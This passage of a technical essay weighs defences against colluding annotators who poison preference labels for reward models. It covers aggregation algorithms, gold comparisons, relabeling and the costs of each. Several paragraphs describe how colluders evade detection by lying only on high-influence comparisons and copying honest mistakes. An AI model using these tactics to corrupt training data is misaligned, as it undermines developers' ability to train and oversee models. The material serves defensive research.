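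Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 annotators who each labeled about a fifth of 5,000 items with three possible classes. The colluders all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest. As their share of the pool grew, the accuracy of Dawid–Skene quickly fell to about 50%, while that of majority voting declined more gradually. The colluders were also right 50% of the time, so this is the accuracy one would expect if the algorithm had given them nearly all the weight. Because they answered half of the items correctly and always agreed with one another on the other half, they would look like the best annotators in the pool.

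In a second test, the colluders made ordinary, independent mistakes on the items they weren't attacking. Dawid–Skene performed well until colluders made up about 20% of the pool. Above that share, it did worse than every other method, including a plain vote.

Attackers can also optimise their answers against a particular algorithm. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, did this for systems that combine numerical ratings. One of their targets gives worker u the weight

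$$w_u = \log\frac{\sum_k D_k}{D_u}$$

where D_u is the sum of squared distances between that worker's ratings and the current consensus. The algorithm alternates between updating the consensus and updating the weights, much as Dawid–Skene does, and a worker who stays close to the consensus gets a high weight.

The simulated attacker knew the algorithm and every honest rating, and chose false ratings to move the results on selected items as far as possible. Each false rating had to stay within the range of the honest ones to avoid looking like an outlier. The attacker gave up on some targets whose results it was unlikely to change, and had the malicious workers rate them much as honest workers did. This raised the malicious workers' weights, giving them more influence over the remaining targets. When malicious workers made up 20% of the pool, their weights were higher than the honest workers'.

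In one dataset, people had rated texts for emotion from −100 to 100, with about ten honest ratings per text. Malicious workers making up 10% of the pool produced an average squared shift of 93.69, or a typical shift of about 10 points. The same number of workers rating at random did much less damage.

Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts the ratings of an item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. Both reduced the damage substantially. The second worked better, but to use it the developer has to know that an attack is happening and how many workers are malicious. Neither was reliable against large attacks. With 30% malicious workers, the median method still had an average squared error of 14.57 on temperature forecasts, which corresponds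 to a typical error of nearly 4 degrees.

Colluders can also use the tactic of answering honestly where lying would achieve little when they label preferences. The size of the damage doesn't apply to preference labels, because a colluder choosing between two responses can't drag an average by choosing an extreme number. The median defence doesn't apply either, because the median of five two-way labels is just the majority vote.

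*Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) reports the most encouraging simulation, which added up to 40 adversaries to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. The ordinary workers were right 60% of the time on average and the adversaries 15%. Two methods that estimated the probability of each answer kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, although the results varied much more from run to run. A vote that weighted people by their past agreement with the consensus became less accurate than a plain majority vote when adversaries made up about 30%. Its weights ran from 0 to 1, so an adversary's label could never count as evidence for the opposite answer.

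With 35% adversaries, the average member of that pool would be right only about 46% of the time, so the successful methods seem to have worked where a simple vote would fail. Access to experts probably helped. When other workers' answers left too much doubt, these methods could consult known experts at five times the price. The adversaries made their errors independently and didn't target particular questions, so the 35% figure is weak evidence about selective collusion.

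### What the guarantees assume

Several papers offer methods that protect better against colluders, some with proven guarantees. Most of these methods assume an honest majority. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) gives workers reputation scores and flags those with unusual patterns of labels. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) presents a method that estimates workers' error rates even when almost half of the workers behave arbitrarily, including by colluding perfectly on selected tasks. But *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) points out that this guarantee requires most workers to label most of the tasks. Collecting five labels per comparison from a pool of 200 workers falls far short of that requirement.

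Ma and Olshevsky try to do without dense labeling. If honest workers follow the one-coin model, their agreement rates come from multiplying one skill value per worker, as in the formula for 2a_jk − 1 above. The algorithm repeatedly estimates each worker's skill from that worker's agreement with others and discards the most extreme estimates at each step, since a few colluders could otherwise push the result anywhere. With n workers, it can tolerate an adversarial share of about

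$$\frac{1}{(2+\epsilon)\log\log n}$$

for any small positive ε. This shrinks as the pool grows, but so slowly that it is still about 16% for 10 billion workers. For 200 annotators the formula gives about 30%, although the result describes very large pools and is only a rough guide for small ones. Ma and Olshevsky also inserted adversaries into 17 real datasets, and their method was the most accurate on 16. On some of the original datasets, without the added adversaries, other methods did better.

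The theory assumes that enough pairs of workers share many tasks. Like Dawid–Skene, it also assumes that an honest worker is equally accurate on every task, which isn't true when some comparisons are near-ties.

These results have a more basic limitation against selective lies. They concern workers' average accuracy, and a good estimate of that doesn't reveal which labels are lies. If three colluders with an average accuracy of 0.855 outvote two honest annotators at 0.9, a perfect estimate of all five accuracies still leads to the wrong label.

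Traganitis and Giannakis look for the colluders as a group. Their method uses the full Dawid–Skene model, under which honest annotators' agreement rates follow a simple mathematical pattern. The method separates the annotators who fit this pattern from those who don't, then combines the suspected colluders' labels into a single vote. It needs more than four honest annotators for two-way comparisons. It also needs either an honest majority or one annotator whom the developer already trusts, to show which group is honest. With a trusted annotator, it can in principle cope with colluders who outnumber everyone else.

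The method performed well in simulations and on real datasets with added colluders, but the paper leaves a theoretical analysis to future work. The method also failed in the case that matters most here, when colluders imitated ordinary mistakes and attacked only a few items. It put all annotators in one group and detected no colluders. Any two annotators shared about 200 items in that simulation, but only 2.5 high-influence comparisons in the running example.

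### How a few trusted judgments can replace an honest majority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove a result that holds even when most raters are dishonest. In their setting, raters score items and a manager wants to select the best ones. The dishonest raters may collude and may know exactly how the honest ones behave. The manager assigns items at random and, after the raters have finished, personally judges a small random sample.

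The task could be impossible if honest raters were in the minority and the manager judged no items. Dishonest raters could behave as honest raters would if the items were shuffled, giving a bad item the ratings that belong to a good one. Both groups would then look equally consistent, as both solutions did in the five-person example.

The manager's judgments break this symmetry. Honest raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one large group. If they make up a fifth of the pool, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The manager can check each group's favorite items against the trusted sample and keep the group that does best. Most pairs of raters haven't rated any of the same items, so the algorithm has to infer the groups from the whole table of ratings.

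Let h be the honest share, β the fraction of items to select, and ε the tolerated loss in average quality. The amounts of work needed, ignoring constants and logarithms, are

$$\text{ratings per rater} \sim \frac{1}{\beta h^3\epsilon^4}, \qquad \text{trusted judgments} \sim \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2}$$

when there are as many raters as items. Neither depends on the size of the dataset. With h = 0.9, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 27,000 ratings per rater but only 200 trusted judgments. The first number is hopeless for annotators who each label 600 comparisons, and it rises further when items outnumber raters. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the one for trusted judgments is close to the minimum.

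The result is about ratings of single items, but a developer could adapt it by giving a comparison quality 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. At ε = 0.01, about 50 of the 5,000 high-influence verdicts could be wrong, which is more than the 43 that selective colluders win, so the tolerated error could cover all of their wins. By the formula, reaching even that level would take about 20,000 trusted judgments, four times as many as there are comparisons to judge. A developer needs few trusted judgments to find out which group is broadly honest, but many more to find a few targeted lies through random checks.

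| Method | Honest annotators needed | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | More than half | Most workers label most tasks |
| Ma and Olshevsky | A majority, with the adversarial share below the formula's limit | Equal accuracy on all tasks; enough overlap between workers |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | More than four for two-way labels | An honest majority or one trusted annotator; no proof |
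| Steinhardt and colleagues | Any fixed share | Random assignment, many ratings per person and some trusted judgments |

### Choosing gold comparisons that colluders would attack

Gold comparisons are ones for which trusted judgments exist before the work starts. Scoring annotators against those judgments prevents colluders from improving their scores by agreeing with one another. However, gold comparisons expose colluders only if they lie on them.

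Suppose a developer picks gold comparisons at random from the running example's 100,000 comparisons. About 5% of them will have high influence. A colluder who lies on every high-influence comparison will get 85.5% of the gold comparisons right, compared with 90% for an honest annotator. On 20 gold comparisons, that is about 17 correct answers against 18. The developer would need about 180 gold comparisons per person before the expected gap reached two standard errors. If all 20 gold comparisons had high influence, the same colluder would get every one wrong.

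The gold comparisons must therefore resemble the comparisons that need protection in flip-impact score, subject and response style. Otherwise, colluders who can estimate influence will know where it is safe to lie. Burke and Klein also warn that a worker's reliability can change and that the worker's answers to test questions may not be typical. A test at sign-up would do little against colluders who start lying later, so the developer should spread gold comparisons throughout the work.

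Colluders can spot gold comparisons that are reused too often. If all 200 annotators receive the same gold comparison, all 20 colluders will see it, whereas a real high-influence comparison goes to only five people. Colluders who tell each other which comparisons they received could then answer the gold comparison honestly. To avoid this, the developer would have to send each gold comparison to only five people as well. Giving every annotator 20 of them would take 800 different gold comparisons.

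Those 800 gold comparisons could expose even the colluders who lie only in groups of three. Suppose honest annotators get gold comparisons right 99% of the time. About six of the 800 would go to at least three colluders, who would all give the same wrong answer. Three honest annotators would almost never err on the same comparison, since the expected number of gold comparisons where this happens is less than 0.01. The six cases would implicate about a dozen of the 20 colluders.

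Colluders could respond by lying only on near-ties, where an honest person might easily have chosen the same response. Gold comparisons are least useful on near-ties, because they require the developer to be sure of the correct label. Steinhardt and colleagues similarly object to gold questions for open-ended work, where several answers can be equally good.

If a trusted person checks comparisons after the labels have arrived, colluders can't recognise the test, and the developer can choose which comparisons to check. In the running example, when three colluders outvote two honest annotators, the labels split three to two. If honest annotators are 90% accurate and the colluders lie only in groups of at least three, about 430 of the 5,000 high-influence comparisons will split this way. Rechecking all 430 would find about 33 of the colluders' 43 false verdicts. The rest would not have split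 three to two, because an honest annotator also made a mistake or a fourth colluder took part.

The check would also help identify the colluders. Each one would have been in a false three-person majority five or six times, compared with 0.6 times for an honest annotator. This count distinguishes them far better than overall accuracy does. The check works less well on harder comparisons. If honest annotators were only 80% accurate, there would be about 1,300 splits to recheck, and an honest annotator would have been in a false three-person majority nearly four times.

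## What does the extra labeling cost, and when is it worth paying?

If a developer labels N comparisons and gives a fraction f of them k labels each instead of one, the total number of labels is

$$N\,\big(1 + f(k-1)\big)$$

In the running example, N is 100,000, f is 0.05 and k is 5, which gives 120,000 labels. Five labels on every comparison would take 500,000. Restricting the repeats to high-influence comparisons therefore avoids 95% of the extra labels that full redundancy would need. (All figures for the running example in this section are calculations.)

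### The price of a label

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated comparison. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the work, and some of the paper's authors helped without pay. Each annotation took between ten seconds and five minutes. The annotators could use search engines and language models. They prioritized comparisons with fairly clear answers and discarded those they couldn't decide. A team that had to label every near-tie would probably pay more. Specialists would cost even more, since $0.70 for a five-minute annotation is $8.40 an hour.

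The table applies these prices to the running example, assuming that honest annotators are right 90% of the time and that colluders lie about every high-influence comparison they receive.

| Labels per high-influence comparison | Total labels | Cost | False verdicts among the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $10,000–$70,000 | 950 |
| 3 | 110,000 | $11,000–$77,000 | 473 |
| 5 | 120,000 | $12,000–$84,000 | 253 |
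| 7 | 130,000 | $13,000–$91,000 | 140 |

Going from one label to five costs $2,000 to $14,000, but each further pair of labels corrects only about half as many verdicts as the pair before it. The developer pays for 21 labels per corrected verdict when going from one label to three, and 45 when going from three to five.

For comparison, going from one label to three on ordinary comparisons, where colluders answer honestly, takes about 28 labels per corrected verdict. Fixing errors on high-influence comparisons therefore does not take many fewer labels than fixing errors elsewhere. Adding the fourth and fifth labels takes 1.6 times as many labels per corrected verdict as adding repeats on ordinary comparisons, which matches the minimum relative influence calculated earlier for buying them.

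### What a fixed budget gives up

A developer who can afford only 100,000 labels has to leave some comparisons out. Putting five labels on each of the 5,000 high-influence comparisons uses 25,000 of those labels, so 75,000 other comparisons get one label each and 20,000 get none.

The developer can limit this loss by leaving out the comparisons with the lowest flip-impact scores. Suppose again that influence is proportional to 1/√r, where r is a comparison's rank. The 20,000 lowest-ranked comparisons then account for about 11% of the summed influence, but only about 2% of the summed squared influence, which is closer to what the Fisher information measures. A comparison whose label can do little harm usually can't teach the model much. However, the score can misestimate how much a model would learn from a comparison, as it did for the long prompts that didn't fit into the embedding model.

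Most research on this trade-off has studied the simpler choice between repeating labels on all examples and repeating them on none. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) compared single labels with up to three, five or seven labels per example, using the same total number of labels each time. The simulated annotators were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. When they were right only 55% of the time, repeats produced the better linear classifier on 5 of 12 datasets, and those were the five with at least 100 features.

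The number of features mattered because more features make a classifier more flexible. Lin and colleagues give the example of learning who counts as a senior citizen from people's ages. If a classifier can only choose a cutoff age, it will place the cutoff roughly correctly despite some wrong labels, and more examples near 65 will help it more than cleaner labels will. But if it can divide ages into any set of ranges, it will fit the wrong labels too. In a test with 500 labels and annotators who were right 75% of the time, linear classifiers did best with single labels, while decision trees and other flexible methods did better with repeated labels.

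An error bound in the paper helps explain why single labels are so competitive. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the number of examples a classifier needs is proportional to 1/(1−2ξ)², where ξ is the fraction of wrong labels. If annotators are 90% accurate, taking the majority of three labels cuts ξ from 0.10 to 0.028. The classifier then needs 28% fewer examples, but each one needs three times as many labels. Under the full bound, repeated labeling was still better for the most flexible classifiers when the budget was 1,000 labels.

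Repeats helped most when annotators were moderately accurate, at about 65% to 75%, much as the majority-vote formula given earlier would suggest.

Labeling each example once worked better with larger budgets, because with enough examples the correct labels outweigh the scattered mistakes. With 50 features, a decision tree and annotators who were right 75% of the time, repeated labels were better until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. With annotators who were right 55% of the time, single labels became better at about 4,000.

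It's hard to say whether a reward model would gain more from repeat labels or from new examples. It is far more flexible than a decision tree, and that flexibility favors repeats. But it starts with features that a language model has already learned, and preference datasets can be large, both of which favor new examples. The crossover points of 4,000 and 60,000 labels almost certainly don't apply to reward models.

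The more important difference is that colluders' mistakes are not independent. If a developer spends the extra 20,000 labels on new comparisons instead, random error in the trained model falls by about 9%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. But colluders also label a tenth of the new comparisons. If 5% of those have high influence, the number of high-influence comparisons with a colluder's label rises from about 500 to 600, and colluders still shift the model by the same amount on average.

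*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides some evidence that more data doesn't fix systematic errors. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons barely improved its reward model, while adding checked ones improved it steadily. Language models had labeled much of the unchecked data, so the errors probably followed patterns that the reward model could learn.

### Spreading labels or concentrating them

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, found strong evidence for spreading labels across utterances. They used three conversation datasets in which three people had labeled the emotion in each utterance. A model was given some of the labels on one utterance and predicted how all three people would label the next. At budgets of 0.5 to 2.5 labels per utterance, they compared spreading the labels as evenly as possible with collecting all three labels for some utterances and none for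 the rest. Spreading gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

This is only weak evidence against adaptive redundancy. The concentrated policy left many utterances without any label, whereas the running example labels everything once before adding repeats. The score was also an average that counted every utterance equally, and broad coverage is the right policy for that measure. A developer who fears an attack cares more about influence-weighted error, and might accept slightly worse labels on ordinary comparisons to reduce that error.

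In another experiment in the same paper, which fits the running example better, Wen and colleagues tested how much one person's label helps to predict another person's label on the same utterance. On one dataset, the first label multiplied the typical probability given to the correct prediction by 1.79, and the second multiplied it by a further 1.25. On a dataset of task-oriented conversations, the factors were 1.20 and 1.07. On a logarithmic scale, the second label was worth 32% to 38% as much as the first across all three datasets. Taking away an item's only label to give another item a third therefore usually loses more than it gains.

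Adaptive allocation helped when the benefit of extra labels was predictable. A policy that estimated each utterance's benefit before buying labels beat spreading them evenly at every budget on two datasets. On the third it never did, and it was significantly worse at one budget, because the available features barely predicted which utterances needed more labels. Simple uncertainty-based rules didn't consistently beat an even spread on any dataset. A developer could test whether influence scores predict the benefit of extra labels by labeling a small sample several times, then training with and without the repeat labels on the highest-scoring comparisons.

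### Canceling repeats that won't change the answer

A developer can also save some of the cost by canceling repeats that turn out to be unnecessary. *Minority Reports* simulated this on about a million recorded answers to yes-or-no questions about street photographs, such as whether an object was a human. The platform had collected at least five answers to nearly every question. The simulated policy estimated how likely each planned answer was to disagree with the eventual majority. It canceled the ones most likely to disagree, but only after a question had at least three answers and fewer than 20% of them were in the minority.

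After a 36-hour warm-up, a version that updated its estimates every hour canceled 35% of the answers. The majority verdict stayed the same on more than 99.9% of questions. At an average of 0.9 seconds per answer, this saved about 92 hours of work. Updating once a day canceled only about 13% of answers. The cuts were uneven, with 9 of 87 annotators losing more than half of their work.

The simpler rule described earlier, which stops once the majority is settled, might save as much. Annotators disagreed with the majority on only 4.2% of answers. If every question had five planned answers and the same disagreement rate, stopping after three matching answers would save about 37% of the answers.

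The study measured quality by agreement with the original majority, so it can't show whether the policy kept the correct answers. Canceling likely dissenters could also help colluders. If a comparison has seven planned labels and three colluders answer first with the same label, the policy might cancel the honest annotators who would have contradicted them. This can't happen with five planned labels, because the policy cancels nothing until three labels match, which is already a majority of five.

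The savings in the running example would be modest in any case, because only 20,000 of the 120,000 labels are repeats. Stopping at three matching labels would save about 7,000 labels, or $700 to $4,900.

### Relabeling only the suspicious labels

In targeted relabeling, the developer labels everything once, trains a model, and only then has someone recheck the labels that the model or an influence function marks as suspicious.

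This can be a cheap way to find honest mistakes. At the success rates in the experiment by Min and colleagues described earlier, a reviewer would find one wrong label for every two suspicious ones checked, compared with one for every eight chosen at random. Even a reviewer who cost ten times as much as an ordinary annotator would correct a mistake for the price of about 21 ordinary labels, compared with 28 for blanket repeats. The success rate would fall as the reviewer worked down the list, so the advantage probably holds only for a small number of labels.

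A model rarely assigns a low probability to a false label on an isolated comparison, so targeted relabeling is better suited to ordinary comparisons than to high-influence ones. High-influence comparisons still need a minimum number of labels from the start.

### Waiting for several people

Some developers train in rounds, and each round needs new labels for the current model's responses. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) note in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* that the developers of Llama 2 and Claude collected human preference labels in weekly batches. Waiting for repeat labels delays the next round.

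If the developer requests all the labels at once, the repeats add little waiting time, because the round already lasts until the slowest reply arrives. Suppose that labels arrive independently, with exponentially distributed delays averaging one day. In a round of 10,000 comparisons with one label each, the last label arrives after 9.8 days on average. With 20% more labels, it arrives after 10.0 days. If the annotators are working at full capacity, however, 20% more labels take 20% more time, so a weekly round takes 8.4 days. At the 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 20,000 extra labels in the running example would take seven to ten weeks.

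Buying labels one at a time is slower. With the colluders attacking, 46% of the high-influence comparisons would need a fourth label after the first three, and 14% would need a fifth, so the developer would have to wait for three rounds of labeling. Ordering the fourth and fifth labels together whenever the first three disagree would remove one round but require about 1,600 more labels.

A deadline also limits the delay. If each label has a 95% chance of arriving in time, 23% of the high-influence comparisons will be missing at least one of their five labels, but only about one in a thousand will have fewer than three. The developer can use the comparisons that have three matching labels and hold the others over to the next round. The drawback is that the responses in those held over come from an older version of the model.

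Redundant labels may be most useful in early rounds. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over several rounds, using a reward model in place of human annotators, and got better results when they allocated more of the label budget to early rounds. A false label in an early round could also affect the responses that the model generates later, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

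Their other main finding was that the most useful comparisons were those whose two responses the current model scored almost equally. The model picked the better response in only about 55% of them. If people find these comparisons just as close, labeling them again will do little to correct the labels.

### Paying for a larger pool

Five independent labels require more than five annotators. Suppose an attacker can get three people into the workforce. With random assignment from a pool of 20, all three would label the same comparison in about 44 high-influence comparisons, giving them a majority each time. In a pool of 200, the expected number is 0.04. A larger pool helps against an attacker who can place only a few people, but not if the share of colluders stays the same as the pool grows. Quick hiring with weak identity checks could increase that share.

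New annotators also need training. If training takes four hours at $20 an hour, it costs $1,600 for 20 people and $16,000 for 200. The $14,400 difference is about what the extra labels cost at the highest *Skywork-Reward-V2* price. Each person would do 6,000 labels in a pool of 20 but only 600 in a pool of 200, so each person's training would be spread over a tenth as much work.

A small pool also makes it much easier to measure annotators' reliability and notice if two of them agree too often, because any two members share about 260 high-influence comparisons, compared with 2.5 in the larger pool. A developer with a small, stable and well-vetted team may reasonably prefer to keep it.

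### Four ways to spend the same money

Suppose an ordinary label costs $0.70 and the developer has $14,000 to spend on extra labels after buying one for each comparison. If we assume an expert charges $60 an hour and takes five minutes per comparison, each expert label costs $5.

| Use of the money | What $14,000 buys | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats on influential comparisons | Four more labels on each of 5,000 | A few isolated comparisons have much of the influence; honest accuracy is above about 0.8; annotators can't choose their work |
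| More comparisons | 20,000 new ones with one label each | Mistakes are mostly independent; the dataset has gaps; the pool is trustworthy |
| Gold comparisons | About 1,650, each sent to five annotators | Bad annotators err or lie often; correct answers are clear; annotators stay long enough for their scores to matter |
| Expert review | 2,800 comparisons | Very few comparisons matter; judging them takes special knowledge; experts are cheap relative to ordinary annotators |

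Gold comparisons are the only option here that also protects the 95,000 comparisons with a single label, because removing a dishonest annotator removes all of that person's labels. With 1,650 gold comparisons, each annotator would answer about 41. But if ordinary labels cost $0.10, the same 20,000 labels would cost only $2,000. That would pay for about 360 gold comparisons, or nine per annotator, which is too few to judge anyone reliably.

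The choice between repeats and expert review depends mostly on their relative prices. If experts are right 99% of the time, reviewing 2,800 high-influence comparisons corrects about 500 verdicts, while repeats correct about 700. Expert review is the better value if an expert label costs less than about five times as much as an ordinary one. An accuracy of 99% is optimistic for many preference comparisons, since the two experts in MultiPref disagreed about half the time.

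Improving ordinary annotators' work is cheaper than hiring experts. In a *Skywork-Reward-V2* test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Giving annotators written guidance for each comparison raised it by 1.1 points, and a full checking procedure with search engines and language models raised it by 3.2. But annotators who use the same tools can make the same mistakes, so their labels become more accurate but somewhat less independent.

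The developer may get the best value by buying three labels for each high-influence comparison and sending only those with disagreements to an expert. About 2,300 of the 5,000 comparisons would need review, bringing the total cost to roughly $18,500. About 57 verdicts would be false, compared with 253 under five labels each. Colluders would have to supply all three labels for a comparison to avoid review. Under random assignment, they would do so on about five comparisons, compared with the 43 where they would hold a majority of five labels.

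This works badly on near-ties. At an honest accuracy of 0.6, the three annotators would disagree on 75% of the comparisons and agree on the wrong answer for about 490 of the 5,000. Experts would probably find near-ties difficult too. The developer should probably leave them with one label each, unless they share a feature that an attacker might want to promote.
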